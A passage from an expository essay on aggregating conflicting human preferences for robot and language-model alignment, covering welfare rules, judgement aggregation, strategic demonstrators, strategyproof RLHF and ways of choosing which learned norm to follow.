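Under the egalitarian rule, doubling the right-keepers' rewards hurts them, because it makes them appear better off and so less in need of help. The doubling doesn't affect the max-quantile rule, but that rule gives one right-keeper as much influence as 99 left-keepers. That may be appropriate when someone has a serious objection, but it is hard to justify for choosing which side of the road to keep to.

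A robot that tosses a coin at every meeting is also unpredictable, and many walkers would be happier if it always used the same side, whichever side that was. These rewards can't represent that preference, because the average reward of a random mixture of policies always lies between the average rewards of the policies in it.

Volume also depends on an arbitrary choice about how to list the actions. Suppose the engineers split "left" into two actions, left by the wall and left near the centre, and nobody minds which one the robot takes. The polytope becomes a triangle. If the robot goes right with probability r, a left-keeper's rank is now (1 − r)² and a right-keeper's is 1 − (1 − r)². The max-quantile rule makes the two equal, so r falls from 50 to 29 percent, and the right-keepers lose influence because the list of actions changed.

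Every rule here except plurality also uses people's opinions of policies they would never follow themselves. A left-keeper's recordings don't show whether she would rather have the robot stop or keep right. Alamdari and colleagues assume that IRL has already recovered her reward accurately.

### The warehouse experiment

The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who watches over five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, risky or in the middle of an incident, which makes 243 states. At each step the inspector can visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or stay put. Unvisited warehouses tend to get worse. Each of the five agents cares about certain warehouses and suffers a penalty for incidents there. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random number, so one agent's penalty for an incident could be up to 20 times as large as another's.

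In one scenario, five agents each cared about a different warehouse. In the other, ten agents each cared about a random selection of warehouses. Before comparing the results, the researchers rescaled each agent's reward to run from 0 (its worst policy) to 1 (its best). The Gini index measures inequality, and 0 means that all agents did equally well. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the agents' rewards, so higher is better. The table gives averages over ten simulated worlds.

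| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, rank of at least 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, rank of at least 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

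The utilitarian rule got the highest total by almost ignoring one agent, which explains its very low Nash welfare with five agents. Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both scenarios, but with ten agents its Nash welfare was slightly lower than Borda count's.

This experiment is good evidence that unequal scales can badly distort a sum of rewards, but much weaker evidence that volume ranks are the best remedy. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules were applied to the raw penalties, while the results were scored on the 0-to-1 scale. Applying that scale before adding the rewards would also have cancelled the random multipliers, but the experiment did not test this.

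Each rule took less than ten minutes to run. Estimating everyone's ranks took longer, up to two hours on 20 processors, because the program compared half a million random policies. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will need better algorithms.

### Settling norms one at a time

When engineers write norms as separate rules, letting people vote on each rule can produce winning answers that contradict each other. Suppose three demonstrators vote on whether the corridor is a quiet zone, whether robots must be silent in quiet zones, and whether this robot may announce itself there. A majority could answer yes to each question, even though the first two answers together rule out the third.

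| | Quiet zone? | Silence in quiet zones? | May announce itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each person's views are consistent. Ben lets the robot speak because he doesn't think robots need to be silent in quiet zones, and Carla lets it speak because she doesn't think the corridor is a quiet zone. But the majority views contradict each other, because most of the group thinks that the corridor is a quiet zone, most thinks that robots must be silent in quiet zones, and most thinks that this robot may speak.

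Two majority decisions can't contradict each other in this way, because any two majorities share at least one member, and that person accepts both statements without contradiction. This reasoning doesn't extend to three decisions, because three majorities may have no member in common.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986, in courts where several judges decide a case together. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952. The modern study of the problem, called judgement aggregation, grew out of a theorem that List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). The theorem shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If the questions include two independent statements and their conjunction ("both are true"), no rule can accept every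 consistent set of individual views, treat all people alike, treat all statements alike, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these demands. It could vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, which would require this robot to stay silent. Voting only on the conclusion would let it speak. But people may disagree about which statements are the premises. Someone who is certain that a robot must warn blind pedestrians may take that as a premise and conclude that the corridor can't be a quiet zone.

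The group can also avoid inconsistency by adopting a statement only if a large enough majority supports it. With k statements, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/k of the people then oppose each adopted statement, so even all the opponents together are fewer than the whole group. At least one person therefore accepts every adopted statement, and because her views are consistent, the adopted statements are too. But this rule leaves many questions unanswered. Here each statement has exactly two thirds of the votes, so the group adopts none of them, and with ten norms each would need more than 90 percent.

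The contradiction also can't arise if people can be lined up along a single dimension, such as from strict to relaxed, so that each statement's supporters are all at one end and its opponents all at the other. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote. Anna, Ben and Carla can't be lined up this way, because each is the only one to reject some statement and so would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. List and Pettit mention that discussion might bring people closer to such an order, though they cite doubts about whether it works.

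Rules that compare whole policies avoid the contradiction altogether, since every point in the polytope is something the robot can actually do.

### Where research stands

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the recent work, most of which is on chatbots trained on comparisons. Much of this work finds flaws in the rules that existing methods apply implicitly. For example, adding near-copies of one answer to the list can change the scores of the others, much as splitting "left" in two did in the corridor. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have near-copies, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

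A practical system has to score all answers with one set of parameters. Researchers have proved that the best overall fit can then rank answer B above answer A even when everyone prefers A. This can't happen when each answer's score can be set independently.

Other work has found that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. An egalitarian needs to tell these populations apart, because a compromise would help only the divided one. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to do so.

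Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose that at the door, 40 people rank order of arrival first, hanging back second and waving older people ahead third. Another 35 rank hanging back first, then waving, then order of arrival, and 25 rank waving first, then order of arrival, then hanging back. Order of arrival beats hanging back by 65 to 35, hanging back beats waving by 75 to 25, and waving beats order of arrival by 60 to 40. A "maximal lottery" chooses at random, with odds such that no alternative beats it on average. Here it chooses order of arrival 50 percent of the time, hanging back 20 percent, and waving older people ahead 30 percent.

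Halpern and colleagues report that, when people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, maximal lotteries have close to the best worst-case guarantee possible for rules that use only anonymous comparisons. But even the best possible guarantee weakens as people answer more consistently, because consistent answers hide how strongly people feel. And if one option beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, so in the corridor the robot would always keep left.

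### What the theorems leave to ethics

The theorems say which demands conflict, but not which to give up. How much equality should count is one such choice. In an example from the survey, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The utilitarian rule is indifferent, while Nash welfare and the egalitarian rule favour the first answer. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) puts all three rules on one scale with the generalized mean,

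((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + ... + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

where uᵢ is person i's reward. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, values close to 0 approach Nash welfare, and very negative values approach the minimum. The second answer scores 2, about 1.73 and 1 on these three settings. The paper's approach is to compute a small portfolio of policies that covers the range of p, which leaves the choice of p to whoever is responsible.

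It also distinguishes judging fairness over many runs from judging it within each one. In the earlier door example, tossing a coin between going first and waving people ahead had a better average for both demonstrators than hanging back. An egalitarian who looks at the long run therefore prefers the coin, while one who cares about each encounter prefers hanging back, because the coin always leaves someone with 0.

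Some people may also deserve more weight than others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to divide a limited number of questions among the people a chatbot is supposed to represent. They prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group's minimum needs unmet even when there are enough questions to meet everyone's. Some set of weights always fixes this, but the designer has to decide what each group needs and who has priority.

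Whether two people's rewards can be compared depends on what a reward stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparison is harder to justify for private feelings than for objective goods, such as getting through a door without falling. Scaling each person's rewards so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1 makes comparison possible, but gives odd results for people with expensive tastes and for those who have learned to want little. For example, a patient who has stopped hoping that anyone will make way for her would score close to 1 when the robot merely avoids bumping into her.

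Finally, every rule for combining rewards assumes that only those rewards matter. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) recommends that engineers agree on principles before choosing a formula, but its method also requires people's own costs to contain all the relevant information. An older man who can't stand for long may have a claim to go through the door first even if he would never ask to, and his reward function would not include that claim.

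## Demonstrators who exaggerate to sway the result

Every method so far assumes that people behaved in the recordings as they normally would. This is reasonable if they didn't know about the robot. But once people know that engineers will pool their recordings, someone may get a robot she likes better by demonstrating something other than what she wants.

Suppose two people show a robot how much of a dirty floor to clean. The first cleans 2 tiles, and the second thinks 6 is right. With maximum entropy IRL, the robot matches the average of the demonstrations, so it cleans 4 tiles if both people are honest. If the second person cleans 10 tiles instead, the average rises to 6, and the robot cleans as many tiles as she wanted.

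Fickinger and colleagues give the general rule. If there are N demonstrators and someone wants the robot to have the feature counts f*, her best demonstration has feature counts as close as possible to

N × f* − (the sum of everyone else's feature counts),

which here is 2 × 6 − 2 = 10.

One person who exaggerates has little effect on the average of a large group. If she wants the average to be 6 tiles and 99 others clean 2 each, she would have to clean 402. On a floor with 10 dirty tiles, she can only raise the average to 2.08, compared with 2.04 if she honestly cleans 6. A group can have a much larger effect. If 60 people clean 2 tiles each and 40 want 6, the honest average is 3.6, but it rises to 5.2 if the 40 clean 10 each.

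Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can readily calculate a good lie for a demonstrator, so the difficulty that some researchers hoped would deter dishonest voters offers no protection here. Finding the most advantageous demonstration is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In their test on a small grid, one demonstrator did best by being honest alongside a person with similar goals and dishonest alongside a person with different ones. The exact calculation requires knowing the other recordings, but a demonstrator who roughly guesses that most people clean too little can tell which way to exaggerate.

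MORAL withstood hostile answers to its questions, but the demonstrations in that test were honest.

### When everyone exaggerates

The first person can retaliate by cleaning fewer tiles. In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when several people each try to pull a weighted average towards their own target, within a limited range. If everyone has a different target, then at equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, at most one person stops short of the limit. Anyone with room to move would adjust until the average matched her target, and the average can't match two different targets.

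If the range is 0 to 10 tiles, the first person cleans none, the second cleans 10, and the robot cleans 5. The same happens for any two people whose targets are on opposite sides of 5, so the robot learns almost nothing about what they wanted. If the targets are 2 and 4 instead, the first person cleans none, the second cleans 8, and the robot cleans 4, so the person whose target is closer to the midpoint gets the result they wanted.

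Wu and colleagues also simulated two people who each answered 10,000 comparisons. A program used the Bradley–Terry model to learn a single ideal point from their combined answers. The two people's true ideal points were −0.1 and 0.3, but each could pretend to have any ideal point from −1 to 1. They took turns changing their answers.

| Step | First person's claimed ideal | Second person's claimed ideal | Learned ideal |
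|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.103 |
| First person responds | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.101 |
| Second person responds | −0.536 | 1 | 0.209 |
| First person responds again | −1 | 1 | 0.024 |

After the last step, neither demonstrator could gain by changing their answers again. Their true ideals were fairly close together, but their final answers made them both look like extremists. An engineer who sorted these answers into groups would greatly overestimate how much the two disagreed.

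A median is harder to manipulate than an average. If three people want 2, 3 and 6 tiles, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 even if the person who wants 6 cleans 10. But this only works if everyone has a single favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Walkers in the corridor don't have such preferences, since a left-keeper may think that right is second best and the middle is worst.

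### Whether people really do this

People change their behaviour when they know that a program is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed data from 657 of them. The songs were random, but participants received different descriptions of how the program learned. Those told that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. Participants also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported changing their behaviour in this way on real platforms, and some said that they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

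This shows that people will give up a small pleasure to influence an algorithm, but not that they will deceive one at other people's expense. Each participant was trying to improve only their own recommendations. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that even a single user with no rivals has reason to exaggerate, because the behaviour that teaches a robot best can differ from the behaviour that earns the most reward. A nurse might swing unusually wide around a patient to make sure the robot notices. If engineers discarded every exaggerated recording, they would lose some of the best teaching.

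### Gibbard's theorem

The average is an easy target, so one might look for a better rule. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that the options are very limited. His 1978 theorem covers rules that may use chance. Suppose people can have any preferences over the outcomes, and each person always has a choice that is best for them whatever the others do. Then the rule must be a random mixture of two kinds of simpler rule:

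- rules that allow only two possible outcomes
- rules that let one person choose from a fixed list of outcomes, some of which may be lotteries.

Fickinger and colleagues apply this theorem to learning from demonstrations by treating each recording as a vote. People submit recordings, and the learning method turns them into the robot's behaviour, possibly with some randomness. Because the number of possible recordings is finite, the theorem applies to any such method, including IRL, imitation and methods not yet invented.

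A majority vote can give people a reason to lie when there are three possible outcomes, but not when there are only two, such as left and right. In the earlier door example, 40 people rank order of arrival first, 35 rank hanging back first and waving older people ahead second, and 25 rank waving first. If the robot copies the most common demonstration, it goes by order of arrival, which the 35 like least. If those 35 wave older people ahead in their recordings instead, waving wins by 60 to 40.

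Scores learned from comparisons have the same weakness, because they rank options by Borda count. In the earlier example with 60 people ranking A, B, C and 40 ranking B, C, A, option B had 140 wins and A had 120. If 21 of the 60 pretend to prefer C to B, B falls to 119 wins and A, their favourite, comes first.

Picking one demonstrator at random and copying that person gives everyone a reason to be honest. Economists call this mixture a random dictatorship, and Noothigattu and colleagues used it as a benchmark. Fickinger and colleagues think none of the rules that the theorem allows are acceptable. That seems too harsh for the corridor, where copying a random walker at each meeting lets each side have its way some of the time. But at the door, the robot would never hang back if that was nobody's first choice, even if everyone would accept it.

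### Making demonstrations matter

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people care only about the outcome. Cleaning 10 tiles is also work, and Fickinger and colleagues use this to escape the theorem. In their model, a demonstrator maximizes

β × (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from the robot's behaviour),

where β says how much the direct consequences of the demonstration matter to her. They call a learning arrangement "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions.

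Suppose rewards are whole numbers, and the robot's behaviour can be worth at most M to any one person. A dishonest demonstration then costs at least β and gains at most M, so lying never pays if β is greater than M. If rewards can be fractions, and the smallest possible loss from a dishonest demonstration is γ, the condition is β > M/γ. (The paper defines M as the most that a single action can be worth, which is enough only if the robot acts once.)

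These bounds cover the worst case, and a much smaller β may be enough. Suppose the person who wants 6 tiles loses one unit for each tile the robot cleans above or below 6, and β units for each tile she cleans above or below 6 herself. With each extra tile, she loses β and raises the average by half a tile, so she gains nothing by exaggerating if β is more than one half. Among 100 people, a β of just over 0.01 is enough. But for something continuous, such as how much room to leave when passing a stranger, a demonstrator may lose almost nothing by exaggerating slightly. γ is then practically zero, and the bound gives no protection.

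Smaller consequences can still reduce lying. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who vote among three options, with ties broken at random. Each person's values for the options add up to one. A voter can gain by lying only if the other two split their votes between her second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. If voting has no other consequences, she gains by lying whenever her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values.

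Now suppose she also has to live with the option she demonstrates, and this matters as much as the result (β = 1). If her values are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she stays honest. If they are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, lying is worth 0.9, so she still lies. The share of values for which lying can benefit her falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

In Fickinger and colleagues' grid world, β had to exceed about 100 before the strategic demonstrator became honest. The total benefit from the robot's behaviour then rose considerably.

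### Where this works, and for whom

The remedy works best if people do the job for a long time before the robot takes over. In an earlier version of the paper, Fickinger and colleagues let each person operate the robot T times, after which the robot acts once and picks the option that is the favourite of the most people. To misrepresent her favourite, a person has to choose something else in at least half of her turns. If her best option is worth at most 1 and she loses at least 0.1 with each wrong choice, she loses at least 0.05T by lying. With more than 20 turns, that is more than she could gain from the robot's single action.

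But a useful robot acts more than once. If it makes 1,000 trips and people care about all of them equally, the same argument holds only with more than 20,000 turns per person. The longer the robot will be in service, the more demonstrators can gain by lying, so this protection is weakest for long-serving robots, which matter most.

Real consequences can also discourage honesty. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences. That is plausible for pranks, but an employee also has reason to hide an unpopular opinion at work. In the corridor, a right-keeper who works among left-keepers may keep left just to avoid collisions. Although faking a recording would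 have real consequences for her, this one reflects the local majority more than her own preference.

The requirement also excludes people who have a stake in the robot's behaviour but don't do the work themselves. A patient who can't walk can't record a demonstration. A visitor who passes once has no reason to think about the consequences of her demonstration, and a paid labeller who compares two videos faces no consequences. Among those who do take part, some can exaggerate more easily than others. Cleaning ten tiles is much less of a burden for a fit person with a free afternoon than for somebody with a bad back.

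Demonstrations also tend to reveal only people's favourites. Fickinger and colleagues describe two people who value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that people take turns choosing actions, and that the robot carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose the actions in order from best to worst. The robot's final choice is random and favours actions that people chose early. In this example, it would pick the middle action only about 30 percent of the time, so learning people's full rankings does not guarantee a good compromise.

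### Strategic answers to questions

Most recent work concerns people who compare options, and who usually face no penalty for lying. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by answering as if they had a different reward. They prove that two existing methods for people with different preferences, one utilitarian and one egalitarian, are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single labeller can make the utilitarian method's policy almost worthless by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

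Kleine Buening and colleagues used a theorem of Gibbard's to prove that a strategyproof method with k labellers can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or 1 percent with 100 labellers.

As a compromise, they estimate each person's reward weights separately and take the median of each weight. To allow for uncertainty, the method chooses the policy whose worst case across the plausible medians is best. They proved a limit on what a liar can gain, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The proof assumes that a policy can set each feature independently, which is often false. For example, a robot that waits longer at the door also delivers the linen later.

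They also proved that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, but this result depends on the median weight approaching the average weight. In the earlier door example, 60 people preferred order of arrival by 1 unit and 40 preferred deference by 3. The median is 1 in favour of order of arrival and the average is 0.6 in favour of deference, however many people there are. The median resists exaggeration because it does not reflect how strongly people feel, even when they have good reason to feel strongly.

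Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They consider a system that faces many separate choices between two options, where each person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each choice. Gibbard's theorem is less restrictive here because this assumption limits the preferences people can have over the combined outcomes. The system can hold a vote on each choice, and people do best by voting honestly because only the direction of a vote counts, not its strength. Random dictatorship is a special case in which each option's probability equals its share of the votes.

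The drawback of a random dictatorship is again that it ignores how strongly people feel. In the door example, always deferring to age is worth a net 60 units more than always going by order of arrival. A random dictatorship defers 40 percent of the time and so gains 24 units, fewer than the 30 from tossing a fair coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how much worse it can do than the best policy. But on four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, it lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. Small groups who feel strongly and disagree with a mild majority did not dominate those datasets, but a hospital corridor could well have such groups.

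Surprisingly, Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof if people answer without noise and the system later faces the same mix of questions. This seems to conflict with the other results because, after training, their model gives each answer with a probability that reflects the votes. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined instead select the policy with the highest score, and an exaggerated preference can change which policy that is. Chatbot developers usually train for a high score too, so they can't count on RLHF being strategyproof.

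Another approach is to reward honesty over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts each worker's weight after every round to give truthful workers more influence or pay. The platform therefore needs a way to tell which answers were truthful. That may be possible when questions have right answers, but if someone says she prefers the robot to keep right, no later event will prove her wrong.

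## Which learned norm to act on in a given situation

Suppose the demonstrators were honest and the robot correctly learned a policy for each norm: keep left, keep right, defer to age, and go by order of arrival. A voting or fairness rule would settle in advance how the robot treats everybody. The robot could instead choose which norm to follow at each meeting, depending on who is there and where it happens.

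### The person or the place

When a norm is a convention, such as which side to keep to, the robot should do what the person coming toward it does. The nurse who sent the robot keeps right, but she wants her linen to arrive without a collision, so the robot serves her best by matching the person it meets, even if that person keeps left. If it could always tell left-keepers from right-keepers, it would match everyone it met one at a time, whereas always keeping left would match 60 percent of them.

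At the door, the nurse's norm can conflict with a bystander's. Suppose her norm is that whoever arrives first goes first, and the robot arrives just before an older man who expects deference. If the robot follows the nurse's norm, the man, who never asked for a robot, has to wait for it. If it follows his norm, her linen is late because of a rule she rejects. A rule telling the robot to follow the person's norm therefore needs to specify which person.

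The hospital could instead set one rule for its doors, so that the robot would only need to know where it is. Location is usually easier to establish than a stranger's habits, and it is sometimes better evidence. Suppose 90 percent of people in one wing keep left, and the robot's camera identifies left-keepers and right-keepers correctly 80 percent of the time. If the camera classifies someone in that wing as a right-keeper, the chance that she is one is only 31 percent, so the robot should keep left. In the shared corridor, where 40 percent of people keep right, the chance is 73 percent, so the robot should keep right.

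*Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies this approach to organisations that make decisions by different policies. The model has to adopt an organisation's policy, not just reproduce its decisions. In one area tested, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's process. Similarly, a robot that gives way to slow walkers might pass every test of deference to age but still fail to give way to an 80-year-old who walks quickly.

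Where places with different norms meet, as in the shared corridor, both norms may not last. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* simulates two populations that prefer different behaviours. Each keeps its own only if the two are about equally strong and start with similar shares of people acting on their own preference. Otherwise, everyone adopts the behaviour that one population prefers. In *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences*, another simulation study, Helbing, Yu and colleagues (2014) found that pressure from local majorities that form by chance can create a shared norm where two behaviours would otherwise coexist. A robot that passes hundreds of people a day could be part of such a majority, so by following the local norm it may also help shape that norm.

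### Learning from reactions

The robot may not know a person's norm at first, but it can adjust afterwards. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a set of policies in advance, each best for a different setting of the preference weights. The robot starts with a default policy, watches the user's face or listens for a reaction, and switches policy if something seems wrong. The policies themselves don't change, and the user doesn't have to answer any questions.

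One formula they suggest for changing the weight on objective i is

Δᵢ = αᵢ × ζ × (observed rewardᵢ − ideal rewardᵢ) − τᵢ,

where ζ measures the reaction, αᵢ sets the size of the change, and τᵢ is a threshold. Suppose the robot hurries through the door and scores 3 on courtesy, where the ideal is 8, and exactly the ideal on speed. The user is clearly annoyed (ζ = −2). With α = 0.02 and τ = 0.05, the weight on courtesy rises by 0.15 and the weight on speed falls by 0.05. Taken literally, the formula also lowers every weight by 0.05 after a neutral reaction. Presumably the threshold is meant to block small changes instead.

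The robot can then pick the best policy for the new weights, or move one step to a neighbouring policy. Small steps make its behaviour look steadier but slow its response to a large change.

Harland and colleagues acknowledge that with this approach the robot always adapts one encounter late. That may mean one awkward meeting with a regular user, but with a stream of strangers it can be worse than not adapting at all. Suppose the robot treats everyone in the corridor as a single user and takes whichever side the last person wanted. If people arrive at random in the 60–40 split, two in a row want the same side only 52 percent of the time, so the robot would do better to always keep left, which suits 60 percent of people.

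The framework supports several users by storing a profile for each and loading it when the user changes. It has no rule for whose reaction counts when the nurse is pleased and the man at the door is offended. It is also a proposal without experiments, and it depends on a program that can identify what a person is frowning about. Because people react only after the robot has made a mistake, Harland and colleagues suggest that the robot may also owe the person an explanation and some form of repair.

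Later work uses more explicit signals or adjusts the weights at a different time. P3L, a method by Kalra and colleagues, adapts to a new user based on their answers to comparisons, and its tests include kinds of users absent from the training data. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) changes the weights during a language model's training. In one setting, this raised accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 percent and shortened the answers, but it does not help a trained model adapt to its current user.

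### What every norm allows

A robot that doesn't know whose norm applies could take only actions that all the norms allow. In the corridor, walking past someone breaks either the keep-left norm or the keep-right norm. If there is an alcove, pulling into it until the other person has gone by probably satisfies everyone. At the door, the robot can hang back, which both sides tolerated in the earlier example.

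To take only actions that every learned norm permits, the robot needs to know what each norm permits, and recordings mostly show what people preferred. The number of permitted actions also shrinks quickly as norms are added. If each of ten norms independently forbids a fifth of the available actions, only about 11 percent of them remain. A norm rules out actions however few people hold it, so one demonstrator who thinks robots shouldn't be in the corridor at all would leave the robot with no permitted action there.

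### Asking

If there is time, a robot can ask which norm a person follows instead of guessing. But a robot and a walker who are eight metres apart and closing at two metres per second meet in four seconds, which leaves little time for a question. The robot can instead signal which side it will pass on, for example by projecting an arrow onto the floor. Most walkers would adapt to a clear signal to avoid a collision.

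The door case is harder to settle by asking, because the question can break the norm it asks about. "Would you like to go first?" is already an offer of deference, and someone who finds such offers insulting will find the question insulting too. The robot would have to ask earlier or ask somebody else.

To ask a good question, an assistant must also keep the right possibilities open. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant that books flights for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. Four flights are available: nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6, and one hour for $9. A reward that weights time nine times as heavily as cost makes the one-hour flight best, and the reverse weighting makes the nine-hour flight best. Adding the two rewards makes the five-hour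 flight best. But each of the four is best for some trade-off in this range, so the assistant should treat all of them as possible and ask Alice before it pays.

### Holding back while the rewards conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider what an agent should do before it gets an answer. People usually combine two sources of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, but this gives badly wrong results when the sources conflict. Suppose one source puts the reward for keeping left at +1 and the other at −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a narrower one centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The robot would be nearly certain that the side doesn't matter, even though both sources rule that out.

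Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a range of possible rewards. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trips, each of which follows the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise.
3. Use maximum entropy IRL to fit one reward to the whole set.

Each fitted reward leads to behaviour whose feature counts lie on the line between those of the two original policies. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, its lowest value on that line is at one end, so the robot never does worse than it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. In the corridor, this guarantee may not rule out weaving, which is also a weakness of other methods that match feature counts.

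To decide when to stop, the robot gives each action the score

Q(s, a) − λ × impact(s, a).

An action's impact is how much it reduces what the robot could still achieve, compared with doing nothing, averaged over the possible rewards. The penalty applies to single actions, not whole plans, so the robot can start a plan and pause just before the step it can't undo.

The test used a small simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which both cake and toast need. With a variant that also allows for errors in individual weights, it left the flour alone, because both large weights might be wrong and the person might have wanted pasta. Which behaviour is better depends on how far one trusts the original rewards.

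Rolling up to the door and stopping is the robot's equivalent of making dough. But if the robot waits there, the older man will probably walk through, so it will have deferred to age whether or not anyone chose that norm. In the corridor, a robot that stops in the middle is in the way. Stopping near a wall works better because the walker can take the open side.

A deeper difficulty is that Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that there is one true reward and that at least one source is wrong about it. Their agent preserves its options because it may learn more later. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same assumption and proves that combining two sources of data narrows down the reward if each leaves open possibilities that the other rules out. But when the nurse and the older man disagree, both sources may be accurate about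 what each person wants, and no further evidence will show which one to follow.

### Choosing at random

The robot can also pick a norm at random, with a probability equal to that norm's share of the demonstrators. It needs to know only the shares, and it must keep to its choice throughout a meeting, as ElevateHead does. When the robot is choosing a side, this method still matches fewer walkers than always keeping left. At the door, the robot follows each group's norm some of the time, which may seem fair over a year. But the older man is there only once, and a random choice does little to explain to him why the robot went by order of arrival.

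### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for an AI system to reflect differing values. They use language models as their main case:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it.
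- A steerably pluralistic model takes on a particular perspective when someone specifies it, such as the values of a culture or a school of thought.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Acting on the norms of a particular person or place is a form of steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes both cultural adaptation and personalization in this category. Choosing a norm at random, with probability proportional to its support, is a form of distributional pluralism.

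Overton pluralism is harder to apply to a robot. A chatbot can explain both norms for the door in one answer, but the robot can go through only once. The nearest equivalent is to present the options and let someone choose. Doing only what every norm allows is close to the opposite, since an Overton answer includes whatever any reasonable view supports. Neither that approach nor holding back fits the three definitions well, probably because a chatbot can add another view in only a few more sentences. A closer match, listed in Halpern and colleagues' survey, is to distil the answers of several policies into a consensus statement.

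Each form of pluralism requires somebody to make a decision. Overton pluralism requires deciding which views are reasonable, and a bad decision can present weak views as equal to strong ones. Steerable pluralism requires deciding which perspectives are acceptable, and broad categories encourage stereotypes, as when a robot assumes that every grey-haired woman expects to go first. Halpern and colleagues add that personalization can reinforce the views people already have, and that some researchers want to limit it. Distributional pluralism requires deciding which population to represent, and it reproduces harmful views in proportion to how common they are.

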